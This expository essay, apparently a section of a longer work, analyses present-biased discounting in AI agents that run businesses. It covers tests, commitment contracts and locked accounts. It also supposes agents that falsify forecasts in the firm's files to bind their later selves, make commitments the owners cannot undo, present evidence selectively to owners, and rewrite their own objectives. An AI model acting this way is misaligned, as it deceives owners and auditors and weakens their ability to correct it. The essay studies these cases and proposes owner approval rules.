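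Some designs can't detect present bias because $\beta$ has no effect on a choice between two future payments. *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same* (2020), a study of human subjects, therefore warns that researchers cannot estimate $\beta$ accurately without a truly immediate option. The sample question that Mazyaki and colleagues print offers payments in one week and in four weeks. Tak and colleagues included immediate payments and used the same 14-day gap starting today, in two weeks and in four weeks. Comparing choices across those starting dates could have revealed present bias, but the surface they fitted depends only on the gap and the extra payment, so it treats all three dates alike.

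*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) uses a design that comes closer. A model chooses once with the smaller reward available immediately and once with both rewards far away, and a switch from the smaller reward to the larger counts as hyperbolic discounting. This is the one-day test of stationary preferences described earlier, which Halevy's experiments showed to be a poor predictor of who would actually change their minds.

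Most of these prompts ask a model what money it would prefer to receive, although a model has no living expenses. An agent that runs a firm is instructed to maximise the firm's profit and may be given an interest rate. It might apply that rate correctly while still giving impatient answers about imaginary money for itself, or it might give patient answers and misapply the rate.

### The same project at two dates

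A direct test needs one agent, one project, two decision dates and no new information. For the equipment upgrade, the tester first tells the agent that it is quarter 0 and asks whether to schedule the upgrade for quarter 1. The tester then tells an identical copy of the agent that quarter 1 has arrived and asks whether to pay the 100. In between, the firm has not signed or spent anything, and the forecast return has not changed. This test is easier to run on software than on a human manager, because the tester can restore a saved agent with exactly the same files and instructions. In a live deployment, the operator may have replaced the underlying model between the two dates, so a cancellation could reflect a different agent.

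Repeating the test with several forecast returns makes it possible to tell the curves apart.

| Forecast return | Exponential | Quasi-hyperbolic | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | Rejects at both dates | Rejects at both dates | Rejects at both dates |
| 120 | Approves at both dates | Approves, then cancels | Rejects at both dates |
| 145 | Approves at both dates | Approves, then cancels | Approves, then cancels |
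| 160 | Approves at both dates | Approves at both dates | Approves at both dates |

The tester should include returns somewhat below 100 too. *Temptation* (2024) notes that some people have a $\beta$ above 1, which it calls future bias, and that they also revise their plans. An agent with a $\beta$ of 1.2 would reject the upgrade in quarter 0 at any return between 87 and 104, then go ahead with it in quarter 1.

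A single cancellation is weak evidence that a language model discounts this way. The model may have changed its answer because the options came in a different order, or it may have no stable valuation of the project. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) found the second problem in a setting unrelated to time, in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They asked six models what a described customer would pay for each of several flights, apartments and hotel rooms, and separately what price change would make the customer indifferent between two of them. That price change should equal the difference between what the customer would pay for the two options, after allowing for their listed prices. Large gaps remained even after they averaged repeated answers, and no single set of values could reproduce both kinds of response.

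The tester therefore has to ask each question many times at each date, with the options in both orders and the wording otherwise unchanged, and compare the approval rates. Random switching would appear at every forecast return and in both directions, whereas present bias should produce cancellations only for returns inside the reversal band.

It also matters whether the second copy can see the first one's decision. If it can, it may go ahead only because the upgrade is already scheduled in its notes. Hiding the notes makes the copy weigh the project afresh, which gives a better measure of its discounting. But a deployed agent usually has its notes, so the test that includes them better predicts its behaviour.

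### Why business records cannot settle it

Without the experiment, a firm would have to infer its agent's discounting from past decisions, which is difficult. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020) study a sophisticated quasi-hyperbolic decision-maker whose payoffs the researcher does not observe, in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, a manuscript made public in 2025. Their first theorem is that for any $\beta$ and $\delta$ a researcher assumes, exactly one set of payoffs explains the observed choices perfectly. The choices alone therefore cannot rule out any values of $\beta$ and $\delta$.

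Suppose the records of the upgrade contain only the refusal in quarter 1 to pay 100 for a return of 120 two quarters later. A quasi-hyperbolic agent with the usual parameters would refuse, but so would an exponential agent with $\delta = 0.82$, which gives a return two quarters away the same weight of 0.67. An exponential agent with $\delta = 0.98$ would also refuse if it expected the installation to cause unrecorded disruption costing 20. Neither exponential agent would have scheduled the upgrade in quarter 0, so a record of that plan would rule both out, but a firm's accounts seldom record what it had planned.

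More data helps, but only partly. Abbring and colleagues use variation in circumstances that they assume affect future payoffs but not current ones. In principle, this usually determines both $\beta$ and $\delta$, or at least narrows them to a finite number of possible pairs. In practice, they can estimate the product $\beta\delta$ precisely, but the two factors separately only poorly. Each decision weighs the next period against the present by $\beta\delta$, and the factors play nearly interchangeable roles in the equations. Abbring and colleagues attribute the poor separate estimates to such data not capturing preference reversals well.

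They suggest looking instead for decision-makers who pay to restrict their own later choices. This would detect a sophisticated present-biased agent but not a naive one, which sees no need for restrictions. An AI agent that never asks for them could therefore still be present-biased.

### Learning the wrong curve from people

A system that learns its objective from human decisions faces the same ambiguity. Suppose it watches a manager with $\beta = 0.7$ and $\delta = 0.98$ decide whether to pay for projects that return money after two quarters. The manager pays for a project costing 100 only if it returns at least 149. If the system assumes exponential discounting, it will conclude that $\delta$ is 0.82. For a project that costs 100 and returns money after 20 quarters, it will then require a return of about 5,300, whereas the manager would have accepted 214. The system never reverses a plan,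 but it rejects almost every long-term investment.

The opposite error, restarting discount weights that are tied to calendar dates, produces reversals. Suppose the manager has such weights and they form a hyperbola, perhaps because the firm faces an unknown risk of closure, and the manager will become more patient as the firm survives. The system questions the manager on one day, measures the hyperbola correctly, and builds an agent that restarts it every quarter. The agent will abandon some plans that the manager would have kept, even though nobody chose a time-inconsistent objective.

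A hyperbola in human choices can also reflect how people judge durations. *Financial Literacy and the Functional Shape of Subjective Time Deformation* (2026) describes an explanation by Zauberman and colleagues, in which people perceive long delays as shorter than they are. If someone discounts exponentially in perceived time, and a delay of $t$ feels like $\ln(1+\kappa t)$, the weight is

$$e^{-\ln(1+\kappa t)} = \frac{1}{1+\kappa t}$$

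which is the hyperbola again. A system that copied the choices would reproduce the person's misjudgement of time, even though software can count quarters without error.

### Forecasts that grow noisier with distance

An agent can also behave like a hyperbolic discounter while caring equally about profit in every quarter. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) shows this with a perfectly patient decision-maker that can only estimate future payoffs, and whose estimates become less reliable the further ahead it looks.

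Suppose that before it studies a project, the agent expects a profit of zero, with variance $\sigma_u^2$ across projects. It then makes a forecast $s$ of the profit $t$ quarters ahead. The forecast is right on average, but its error has variance $t\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. The agent's best estimate combines the forecast with its initial expectation according to how reliable each one is. For normally distributed profits and errors, the estimate is

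$$\frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_u^2 + t\,\sigma_\varepsilon^2}\; s = \frac{s}{1+\kappa t}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sigma_u^2}$$

If each additional quarter ahead adds error variance equal to 25% of the variance across projects, $\kappa$ is 0.25. The agent then halves a forecast for four quarters ahead, just as the hyperbolic agent would halve a guaranteed profit at that distance.

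The match holds only if the initial expectation is zero. If the typical project earns 50, the agent moves distant forecasts towards 50. It would raise a forecast for four quarters ahead from 20 to 35, which no discount function does.

Like the hyperbolic agent with the licence, this agent can switch from a later option to an earlier one as both approach. But it switches in response to new information, because its forecasts improve as the dates get closer. Gabaix and Laibson point out that such a decision-maker does not want to bind its later choices, since it expects to know more later and agrees with its future self about what matters.

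The upgrade test can distinguish a patient agent with noisy forecasts from a quasi-hyperbolic agent if the tester replaces the forecasts with guaranteed payments. The patient agent then takes 100 and 120 at face value and approves the upgrade at both dates, while the quasi-hyperbolic agent still cancels. Most of the experiments on language models already offered definite sums, so noisy forecasts can explain the impatience they found only if a model doubted that the money would arrive.

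If a designer mistook this caution for a preference for early profit and wrote the measured curve into the objective, the system would discount distant profit twice. A forecast for four quarters ahead would get a weight of 0.25 instead of the 0.5 that caution alone gives. The curve would also apply to signed contracts, which need no such correction.

### Agents that have run a business

Trials in which AI agents run businesses are more relevant here than questionnaires, and agents in them have abandoned plans. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested language models on running a simulated vending machine over many months, which involved ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. The score was the agent's net worth at the end, so the objective involved no discounting. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made money in most runs, but every model had runs that collapsed. Agents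 misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or became stuck in long, irrelevant exchanges.

In these failures, the agent seems to lose track of the facts. An agent that sends someone to restock from a delivery that hasn't arrived is wrong about the present, and it would make the same mistake with any discount function. Forgetting orders suggests lost context, but Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between the collapses and when a model's context window (the text it can take into account at once) filled up.

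Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an episode that looks more like present bias. The company let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its office for about a month. After an employee questioned its generous discounts, the agent announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. A present-biased agent might give up later profit in this way to please the current customer. But customers kept asking for discounts, and Anthropic suspected that training as a helpful assistant had made the model too ready to agree. The agent may also have failed to keep track of its decision. The trial didn't separate these explanations, and it used a model that Anthropic has since replaced.

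A tester could use a simulated business to distinguish forgetting from present bias. The tester could save the simulation on the day the agent adopts a plan, then restore it with a later date and the same facts, and run it both with and without a note of the plan. If the agent keeps to the plan only when it has the note, forgetting is a likely cause. If it drops the plan even with the note, and mainly when a cost has just fallen due, present bias is the better explanation.

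## Commitments that bind the agent's later decisions

An agent that foresees its own plan reversals has a reason to prevent them. In quarter 0, a sophisticated quasi-hyperbolic agent wants the equipment upgrade but knows it will cancel the upgrade in quarter 1. If it can remove the option of cancelling, or make cancelling expensive enough, it gets the upgrade. Economists call this a commitment. Lattimore and Hutter write that an agent that expects to become short-sighted for a while may gain by paying for one.

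### What a commitment is worth

In quarter 0, the sophisticated agent values the upgrade at 10.5, so it would give up as much as 10.5 of that quarter's profit to guarantee the upgrade. One way to do this is to sign a contract with a cancellation fee. If the fee is due immediately on cancellation, it must exceed 19.3, the quarter-1 self's gain from cancelling. If it is due a quarter later, it must exceed 28.2, because the quarter-1 self gives it a weight of only 0.69. A large enough fee costs the agent nothing, since the agent goes ahead with the upgrade and never pays it.

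A fee that is slightly too small is worse than no fee. Suppose the agent's $\beta$ is 0.7 but it believes its later selves will have a $\beta$ of 0.75. It then expects to value the upgrade at −13.6 in quarter 1 and thinks a fee of 14 will be enough to stop it from cancelling. When quarter 1 comes, it values the upgrade below −14, so it cancels and pays the fee.

A naive agent would not pay for a commitment because it expects to go ahead anyway. It may still accept one by accident, for instance if a supplier charges slightly less for a non-cancellable order. It might also learn from experience to use commitments. Laibson (2018) raises this possibility for people who choose based on how past arrangements turned out rather than on forecasts of their own behaviour.

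The timing of the commitment matters more for the hyperbolic agent. In quarter 0 it would pay up to 3.8 to commit to the later licence sale, but by quarter 5 it would pay only 0.6, and from quarter 6 it prefers the early sale and would pay nothing. The most the quasi-hyperbolic agent would pay rises from 14.8 in quarter 0 to 17.0 in quarter 7, so it can wait until the last quarter before the early sale to commit.

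Firms sign binding contracts for ordinary reasons, such as a lower price, so a binding contract does not prove that an agent is present-biased. Laibson (2015) therefore defines commitment as a restriction on one's own choices that brings no other benefit, and observes that people rarely choose such restrictions outside experiments.

### Contracts, down payments and specialised assets

The agent can also make a non-refundable down payment of 20 in quarter 0. It then owes only 80 in quarter 1 and values going ahead at +0.7. The down payment lowers the quarter-0 value of the upgrade from 10.5 to 4.2, because the agent no longer discounts that 20. Any down payment between about 19.4 and 33 would make the agent go ahead in quarter 1 and still give the upgrade a positive value in quarter 0. A cancellation fee is cheaper for the agent, but someone has to be willing and able to collect it.

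Longer projects need a fee at every point where the agent might give up. *On the Value of Penalties in Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Albers and Kraft, 2017) describes a procedure for setting these fees. It works backwards from the last step of the desired plan, adding just enough to the cost of each alternative that continuing looks slightly better to the agent. The agent then follows the plan and never pays a fee. The procedure is quick when the desired plan is known, but finding the best plan and fees together is computationally hard for large projects.

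Albers and Kraft also compare fees with prohibitions, which remove options. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) points out that a deadline is a prohibition because it removes the option of doing the task later. Albers and Kraft prove that an agent may need a final reward up to $1/\beta$ times as large to finish a project under prohibitions as under fees, or about 1.43 times as large when $\beta = 0.7$.

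This advantage may be of little use to a firm. The agent in the model is naive, and in the extreme case it keeps working because it always plans to take a shortcut at the next step, but a small fee stops it from ever taking one. It needs less reward to keep going, but with $\beta = 0.7$ it does nearly three times as much work as the shortcut would have required, so a firm that pays for the work would prefer the shortcut.

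Specialised assets can stop the agent from reversing an investment because they have little resale value. In quarter 2, with the upgrade installed, the agent values the coming return of 120 at 82.3, so it would sell the equipment for 90, even though an exponential agent would value the same return at 117.6. If nobody else would pay more than 82 for the equipment, the agent keeps it.

### Money that takes a quarter to withdraw

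Laibson's 1997 paper models commitment through an illiquid asset. A consumer holds some wealth as cash and some in an asset that takes one period to sell. Selling the asset provides no money in the current period, so the consumer is choosing between spending next period and spending later, and present bias does not affect that choice. Laibson compares such assets to the goose that laid golden eggs, because they yield benefits over time and lose value if the owner tries to get everything out at once.

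A firm could apply the same idea to the upgrade. Suppose the 100 is already in an account that can pay the supplier immediately but releases money for any other purpose only after a quarter, with 2% interest. In quarter 1 the agent values the upgrade at 80.7. It could instead withdraw the money and receive 102 in quarter 2, but it values that at 70.0, so it buys the upgrade. If the forecast return had fallen to 60, it would value the upgrade at 40.3 and withdraw the money. The account makes the agent choose as an exponential agent would, and nobody has to set a fee.

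Requiring a quarter's notice before any dividend would likewise stop the agent from paying out the cash reserve it had planned to keep. The firm could still use the reserve immediately to cover a loss.

In Laibson's model, the consumer can lock up only the wealth it already has, and cannot stop its next self from spending the next period's income. A firm's agent has the same problem if the money for the upgrade comes from quarter-1 revenue. The agent also will not willingly fill the account from cash it could pay out today, because it would then count the full cost in quarter 0.

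Instant credit removes the protection. If the agent can borrow 100 against the money in the account, it cancels the upgrade, takes the loan and pays out the cash. Laibson estimated the effect of instant credit on an economy of present-biased consumers, using figures chosen to match the United States. With $\beta = 0.6$, the capital stock falls from 3.0 to 2.7 times annual output, and consumers would need a one-time payment worth 9% of annual output to accept instant credit. His calculation leaves out emergencies, when quick access to money is valuable.

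### Instructions, permissions and sabotage

A software agent can also change the conditions under which its later versions work. For example, it could schedule the supplier's order to go out automatically and give up its permission to cancel orders. This works only if its later versions cannot restore that permission.

A note telling the later version to go ahead is weaker, because that version can read the note and still prefer to cancel. The note is enough only if the agent is "resolute". *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) uses this term for an agent that evaluates a complete plan when it adopts it, then carries it out even when departing from it would have a better result. The paper argues that other parties will refuse to deal with an agent known to break its contracts. The quarter-0 self cannot punish the quarter-1 self in this way, because it has already made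 its decision.

The threat of losing future projects could supply the missing penalty. Suppose a similar upgrade comes up once a year, and each self expects that a single cancellation would lead all later selves to cancel theirs. Going ahead costs the current self 19.3 but protects future upgrades that this self values at 127. The selves can keep to this rule of going ahead as long as an upgrade comes up at least every 21 quarters. However, a later self might decide that one lapse doesn't count. Laibson mentions such personal rules in the 1997 paper and says it is unresolved which equilibrium the selves will follow.

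Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that an artificial general intelligence might use harsher methods on its future self, deliberately reducing that self's intelligence and resources, or limiting or corrupting the information it receives. The future self would know what its past self wanted and would mostly share those aims. It would also know that its past self had been more capable, so it might follow the old plan to avoid making a worse decision of its own.

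In the upgrade example, the quarter-0 self could easily misinform the quarter-1 self. The quarter-1 self goes ahead with the upgrade if it expects a return of more than 149, so changing the forecast in the firm's files from 120 to 150 would be enough.

Miller and Yampolskiy explain that weakening the future self fails if it will face too many possible situations for the past self to specify what to do in each likely one. The weakened agent would then have to decide for itself, and might decide badly. Running a firm seems to be such a case, because demand, prices and suppliers change in ways that a plan cannot list in full. The false forecast can also cause bad decisions when conditions change. If demand collapses and the true return falls to 60, an agent that trusts its files still buys the upgrade. The forecast would also mislead managers and auditors who use the same files.

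### When both sides would rather cancel

A contract commits the agent only if the other party holds it to the terms. Suppose the contract forbids cancellation, but the supplier would lose only 8 if the agent cancelled. In quarter 1 the agent would pay up to 19.3 to be released. Any payment between 8 and 19.3 would leave both better off as they judge it in quarter 1, so they are likely to agree on one. The firm then loses the upgrade and also pays for the release. A sophisticated agent would expect this and not sign.

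A contract with an outsider who has no stake in the upgrade is even weaker. Suppose the agent promises to pay a bank 25 if it cancels the upgrade. The bank gets nothing if the upgrade goes ahead, so it gains by accepting even a small payment to release the agent. Laibson leaves forced-savings contracts out of his model partly for this reason. With a fixed final date, the parties would renegotiate the last contract that matters, and because they would expect this, the earlier contracts would fail too.

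He also gives a legal reason. US courts generally enforce agreed damages that reflect the other party's likely losses, but not penalties meant only to deter a breach. The bank in the example loses nothing if the agent cancels, so it probably could not collect the 25.

Both problems are smaller if cancelling would really cost the supplier more than 19.3, perhaps because it has already made custom parts. The supplier then won't release the agent for any sum the agent is willing to pay, and a court has a real loss to compensate. The timing of damages still matters, because they have to exceed 28.2 if the firm would pay them a quarter later.

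### The cost of losing flexibility

So far the return has been certain. Suppose instead that the agent will learn in quarter 1 whether the upgrade returns 120 or only 60, and that the chance of 60 is $p$. A non-cancellable contract is then worth

$$0.7\,\big[-98 + 0.98^3\,(120 - 60p)\big]$$

in quarter 0. This is positive only when $p$ is below about 26%. At higher values the agent does better without the contract, even though it will then cancel in both cases.

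Less rigid commitments lose less value. With a cancellation fee of 20, due at once, the agent goes ahead if the return is 120, but pays the fee and cancels if the return is 60, because it values going ahead in that case at −59.7. The table compares this fee with the non-cancellable contract and the account that takes a quarter to release money. Each figure is the gain in quarter 0 over having no commitment.

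| Chance that the return is 60 | Non-cancellable contract | Cancellation fee of 20 | Account with a quarter's notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +6.5 | +8.0 | +9.4 |
| 20% | +2.6 | +5.6 | +8.4 |
| 30% | −1.4 | +3.2 | +7.3 |
| 40% | −5.4 | +0.8 | +6.3 |

Setting the fee requires some knowledge of $\beta$, because the minimum is 7.8 when $\beta$ is 0.8 and 30.9 when it is 0.6. An unnecessarily high fee costs more whenever the agent has a good reason to cancel. *Penalty Bidding Mechanisms for Allocating Resources and Overcoming Present Bias* (2019) proposes a mechanism in which participants bid the penalties they would accept, so it needs no information about how biased each participant is.

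The account does best in the table because only the upgrade's return is uncertain. It would do worse if the firm might urgently need the 100 for something else in quarter 1. The firm could allow withdrawals in emergencies, but a present-biased agent would then gain by exaggerating them.

*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies this problem for a person who divides a fixed sum between spending now and saving. The person chooses which divisions to allow before learning how valuable current spending will be, and nobody else can verify that value. The best rule always includes a minimum level of saving, and under a condition that many common distributions of need satisfy, the minimum is the only restriction.

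A later self with $\beta = 0.7$ spends as if its need were 1.43 times as great as it is. When its need is at the top of the range, it wants to spend more than even the greatest possible need would justify, so capping spending there loses no useful flexibility. Amador and colleagues also solve a version with only two levels of need. With $\beta = 0.7$, the best rule leaves the person a choice only if spending is at least 1.43 times as valuable in the urgent case as in the ordinary one. Otherwise, the best rule is a single fixed amount.

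These results assume diminishing returns to spending, which is reasonable for repairs or maintenance but doesn't hold for profit itself in the agent's objective. If an outsider can verify the emergency, the trade-off disappears, because the contract can state when the agent may withdraw the money.

### Contracts that profit from the bias

The supplier might design the cancellation clause to exploit the agent. Suppose it cuts the price of the upgrade from 100 to 98 and adds a fee of 17, due immediately on cancellation. A naive agent expects to go ahead, so it ignores the fee and signs to get the discount. In quarter 1 it values going ahead at −17.3, which is worse than paying the fee, so it cancels and pays 17 without getting the upgrade. If the fee were 18, the agent would go ahead, and the contract would be a useful commitment. An owner reading the two contracts would have little reason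 to suspect that the one with the lower fee exploits the agent.

Balzer and Young (2026) give a similar example from consumer credit in *The Depth and Reach of Exploitation*. One loan has fixed repayments, while the other has low minimum repayments and allows early repayment. A naive borrower picks the flexible loan expecting to repay early, but then makes only the minimum payments and owes more interest than expected. A sophisticated borrower picks the fixed loan as a commitment.

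Suppose the quasi-hyperbolic agent must choose between the fixed loan, which requires 102 next quarter, and the flexible one, which requires either 101 next quarter or 140 the quarter after. If the agent is naive, it takes the flexible loan, planning to pay 101. When the payment is due, it values the later 140 at only 96, less than the 101 it owes now, so it defers. The lender could set the later payment as high as 147 and the agent would still defer, unless it could refinance elsewhere.

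In Balzer and Young's model, customers can pay a cost to understand their own bias, and they do so if exploitation would cost them more. This restrains a monopolist, since a harsher contract leaves it with fewer naive customers. Competing lenders lack this restraint, because each must offer whatever looks best to naive customers or lose them to a rival. Competition can therefore deepen exploitation, although customers gain from better terms overall.

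The model relies on customers having different costs of becoming sophisticated. Firms that all used the same AI agent might have nearly the same cost, such as the price of testing the agent for present bias. A monopolist could then extract up to roughly that amount from each firm without giving any of them a reason to test.

Harsh terms for taking money early do not prove exploitation, however. Chatterjee and Garrett (2026), in *Competitive Credit and Present Bias*, model a borrower whose patience varies at random but whose preferences are time-consistent. Competing lenders still offer good terms for patience and worse terms for early spending, even when the borrower correctly predicts how patient it will be. That borrower gets the best deal possible given that lenders must break even and cannot observe its patience, so a regulator could not improve it. Before concluding that a lender had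 exploited an agent with such a loan, the agent's owners would need to know whether the agent had correctly predicted its own repayments.

### Who else a commitment binds

A non-cancellable contract binds the whole firm, including its owners. Suppose the owners discount exponentially at 2% and the forecast return falls to 60 in quarter 1. They value going ahead at −42.4, so they would cancel if they could. They might also want to sell the plant, or replace the agent with one that discounts exponentially and needs no commitments, but the contract would still be in force.

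A restriction inside the firm can avoid this if the owners can lift it but the agent cannot. The sophisticated agent may still want a commitment that even the owners cannot undo, because it expects its quarter-1 self to ask them for permission to cancel the upgrade, and perhaps to present the evidence selectively. If it thinks there is an even chance that they will agree, the restriction is worth only 5.2 to it instead of 10.5. It would therefore pay up to 5.2 more for the stronger commitment, even though it wants the same upgrade as the owners when it makes that commitment.

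An agent with this incentive might sign a long contract with an outsider or discard the credentials needed to reverse an order, even if it isn't hostile to its owners. Owners can limit the danger by requiring their own approval for any contract or change in permissions that would outlast the current quarter.

The owners can also impose the commitment themselves. Suppose they approve 100 for the upgrade in quarter 0, and count any money the agent doesn't spend towards its profit only a quarter later, with interest. This gives the agent the same choice as the account with a quarter's notice. The owners can apply the rule to future revenue as well as existing cash, and they don't need a court or a supplier to enforce it. It also works on a naive agent, which would never have asked for it. Factory discipline, which Laibson discusses in the 2018 lecture, is a human parallel. In return for a wage,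 workers let the employer decide how they work for a fixed period each day.

The budget needs review dates that the agent cannot move. If the agent could call a review at any time, it would call one in quarter 1 and argue for cancelling. The bias does not affect a quasi-hyperbolic agent's advice as long as the review comes at least a quarter before any of the money is due. For a hyperbolic agent, the review may have to come earlier. In the licence sale, for example, it has to come by quarter 5.

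Owners still have to decide how much discretion to leave between reviews, because the agent usually knows more about the business than they do. Amador and colleagues apply their model to citizens who set limits for a government that knows more than they do but is biased towards spending. The best rule again always includes a cap on spending. For a present-biased agent, the equivalent is a cap on payouts to owners, with freedom to choose any amount below it. Halac and Yared study governments whose private information stays relevant from one period to the next. They point out that a fiscal constitution cannot prescribe a policy for every shock, so some discretion may be best.

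Fixed reviews can also delay good projects. If the agent discovers the rewiring project just after an annual review and has to wait for the next one, the firm loses 68 of the project's value of 880 under exponential discounting. The firm would lose far more by leaving the decision to a naive agent, which would never start the work. But the budget works only if the owners keep to it. If they press for a larger dividend whenever a cost falls due, they would recreate the reversal.

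## Rewriting the objective to stop the reversals

A contract or a locked account protects one project at a time. An agent that can edit its own objective could protect all of its plans at once by changing the weights its later versions will use. It would attach today's weights to calendar dates, so that later versions value each quarter's profit as the current version does.

Miller and Yampolskiy give the formula for an agent that starts with a weight of $1/(1+t)$ on whatever arrives $t$ periods from now, which is the hyperbolic curve with $\kappa = 1$. After the rewrite, the weight is

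$$\frac{1}{1+t+m}$$

where $m$ is the number of periods since the rewrite. Suppose the agent makes the change in quarter 0 and takes a decision in quarter $k$. Then $m = k$, and profit due in quarter $s$ is $t = s-k$ quarters away, so its weight is

$$\frac{1}{1+(s-k)+k} = \frac{1}{1+s}$$

The decision date cancels out of the formula, so the list of weights is the same at every decision date. The formula therefore meets Lattimore and Hutter's condition for time consistency, which requires every later list to be a multiple of the first.

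The same change works for any discount function. The agent replaces $D(t)$ with $D(t+m)$, and how it discounts afterwards depends on the curve it started with.

### What the quasi-hyperbolic agent becomes

The rewrite does not change how an exponential agent ranks plans, because its new weight is $\delta^{t+m} = \delta^m \delta^t$ and the factor $\delta^m$ scales the value of every plan equally.

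A quasi-hyperbolic agent that freezes its weights in quarter 0 gives that quarter a weight of 1 and every later quarter $s$ a weight of $\beta\delta^s$. The later weights all contain the same factor $\beta$, so present bias affects only trade-offs between quarter 0 and later quarters. From quarter 1 on, the agent ranks plans as an exponential agent with $\delta = 0.98$ would.

This agent carries out the equipment upgrade, which it now values at +15.2 in quarter 1 instead of −19.3. It still puts off the rewiring project once, but does the work in quarter 1, whereas a naive agent without the rewrite would never do it. A sophisticated agent gains less because it would have waited at most two quarters without the rewrite. On this project it gains 18, 12 or nothing, depending on which schedule its selves expected to follow.

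The one remaining quarter of present bias can still cost the owners money. With a credit line of 1,000 at 3% a quarter, the agent draws the full amount in quarter 0 and pays it out, as before. It then repays the loan in quarter 1, so the owners' loss, measured with exponential discounting, is about 9 instead of 470.

### The hyperbolic agent's falling discount rate

With a general $\kappa$, the frozen hyperbolic weight is $1/(1+\kappa(t+m))$. To find the agent's discount rate $T$ quarters after the rewrite, divide the weight of the quarter it is in by the weight of the next one and subtract 1:

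$$\frac{1+\kappa(T+1)}{1+\kappa T} - 1 = \frac{\kappa}{1+\kappa T}$$

This rate falls over time under the rewrite, so the agent grows steadily more patient. It would otherwise be 25% in every quarter. The last column of the table shows how much a project costing 100 must return after 20 quarters for the agent to accept it.

| Quarters since the rewrite | Discount rate per quarter | Return needed after 20 quarters |
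|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 600 |
| 4 | 12.5% | 350 |
| 20 | 4.2% | 183 |
| 40 | 2.3% | 145 |
| 46 | 2.0% | 140 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 119 |

For several years the change brings the agent closer to what owners with a 2% market rate would want. The machine that costs 100 and brings in 8 a quarter for 20 quarters is a good investment for them. An agent that re-applies the hyperbola refuses it every quarter, while one with frozen weights starts buying such machines 12 quarters after the rewrite.

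Later the agent becomes too patient for its owners. Its discount rate equals the market rate $i$ when $T = 1/i - 1/\kappa$, which is 50 − 4 = 46 quarters, and is lower from then on. (With a $\delta$ of 0.98, which is a rate of 2.04%, the rates are equal at 45 quarters.) After 100 quarters, the agent would pay 100 for a return of 125 in 20 quarters, because it values the project at +4.8. Owners who discount at 2% value it at −15.9.

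The figure of 46 quarters applies to projects that pay back within one quarter. For longer projects the agent becomes too patient sooner, because its required return grows with the project's length like simple interest, while the market's grows like compound interest. For a 20-quarter project, the owners need 149, but the agent accepts less from quarter 38 onward. For a 40-quarter project, it accepts less than the owners need from quarter 30 onward.

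Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, sees this growing patience as an advantage. He defines an agent's effective horizon as the number of periods that hold half of its remaining weight. For an exponential agent with $\delta = 0.98$, that horizon is always about 34 quarters, and some tasks will need a longer one. If the weights are fixed by date and fall as a power of the date, the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, so nobody has to choose its length in advance. Hutter remarks that people seem to plan in a similar way, looking perhaps as many years ahead as they have lived. A growing horizon suits an agent that faces unknown tasks over an unlimited future, but a firm can compare its projects with a market interest rate, which does not fall as its software ages.

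The frozen hyperbolic weights still add up to infinity, so the agent might instead freeze weights with the denominator raised to a power above 1. If it squared the denominator, its horizon by Hutter's measure would be 4 quarters at the time of the rewrite, and 40 quarters later it would be 44 quarters.

A planning program may need adjusting to use such weights. Lamont and colleagues, who built the simulated procrastinator, also tested power weights fixed by date. These weights become very small over time, and so do the differences in value between competing plans. The program's bonus for exploring new options could then outweigh those differences and make its behaviour erratic. To prevent this, the researchers cut the bonus to a tenth and sampled ten times as many possible futures. An agent could also divide all its weights by the current quarter's weight before each search, without changing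 its ranking of plans.

### Whose weights the rewrite keeps

At each date, the agent prefers to fix the discount weights it has at that date. If the quasi-hyperbolic agent rewrites its objective in quarter 1 instead of quarter 0, it gives quarter 1 full weight and cancels the upgrade. In quarter 0, the agent would therefore give up as much as 10.5 to make the rewrite happen one quarter earlier.

If the hyperbolic agent with the licence to sell freezes its discount weights by quarter 5, it waits to sell for 130 in quarter 10. If it freezes them in quarter 6, it commits to selling for 100 in quarter 8. The agent is time-consistent in both cases, so the owners cannot tell from its consistency which sale they will get.

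Copies of the same agent can also disagree. Suppose one copy froze its discount weights in quarter 0 and another in quarter 20. In quarter 40, the first discounts at 2.3% and the second at 4.2%, so only the first would accept a return of 3% over one quarter. If a firm ran both copies, one division could make an investment that another had rejected.

Miller and Yampolskiy also describe a rewrite that makes preferences depend on the time since the agent's creation. This is also consistent, but it restores the weights the agent had when it was created. A hyperbolic agent that had been running for 40 quarters would immediately drop from a discount rate of 25% to one of 2.3%. It would then accept projects that it would reject under its current weights, so it would prefer to count time from the rewrite.

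The change may also cost money, such as for staff time and testing. A fully naive agent sees no use for it. A less naive agent might learn from its records that it keeps cancelling good projects, yet still trust itself to carry out the rewrite next quarter. If the rewrite costs 100 and saves 20 in every later quarter, the choice has the same numbers as the rewiring project, and the agent puts it off every quarter. It acts at once only if one quarter's saving exceeds about 46% of the cost. A one-line change to a file would probably meet that test, but a rewrite that required months of retraining might not.

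### Would a capable agent make the change?

A common claim is that a capable AI agent will remove its own hyperbolic discounting. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro makes the general argument behind this claim. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) describes tendencies that he expects in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design unless something counteracts them. One is that self-improving systems clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) adds that a system with inconsistent preferences can lose resources without gaining anything it values, and that others have a reason to seek out such weaknesses. A self-improving system can look for these weaknesses before anyone exploits them, so he expects it to remove them if doing so takes few enough resources.

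The plan reversals described earlier cause losses of this sort, such as the 5 spent on a survey for an upgrade that the agent then cancels. However, Miller and Yampolskiy deny that an agent with such preferences must be irrational. At any one date its preferences can be complete and free of cycles, and it can act on them correctly. It disagrees with its later selves, but disagreeing does not make two people irrational. Their case for the rewrite is instead that the present self has preferences about how later selves should trade one quarter against another, and the rewrite satisfies them.

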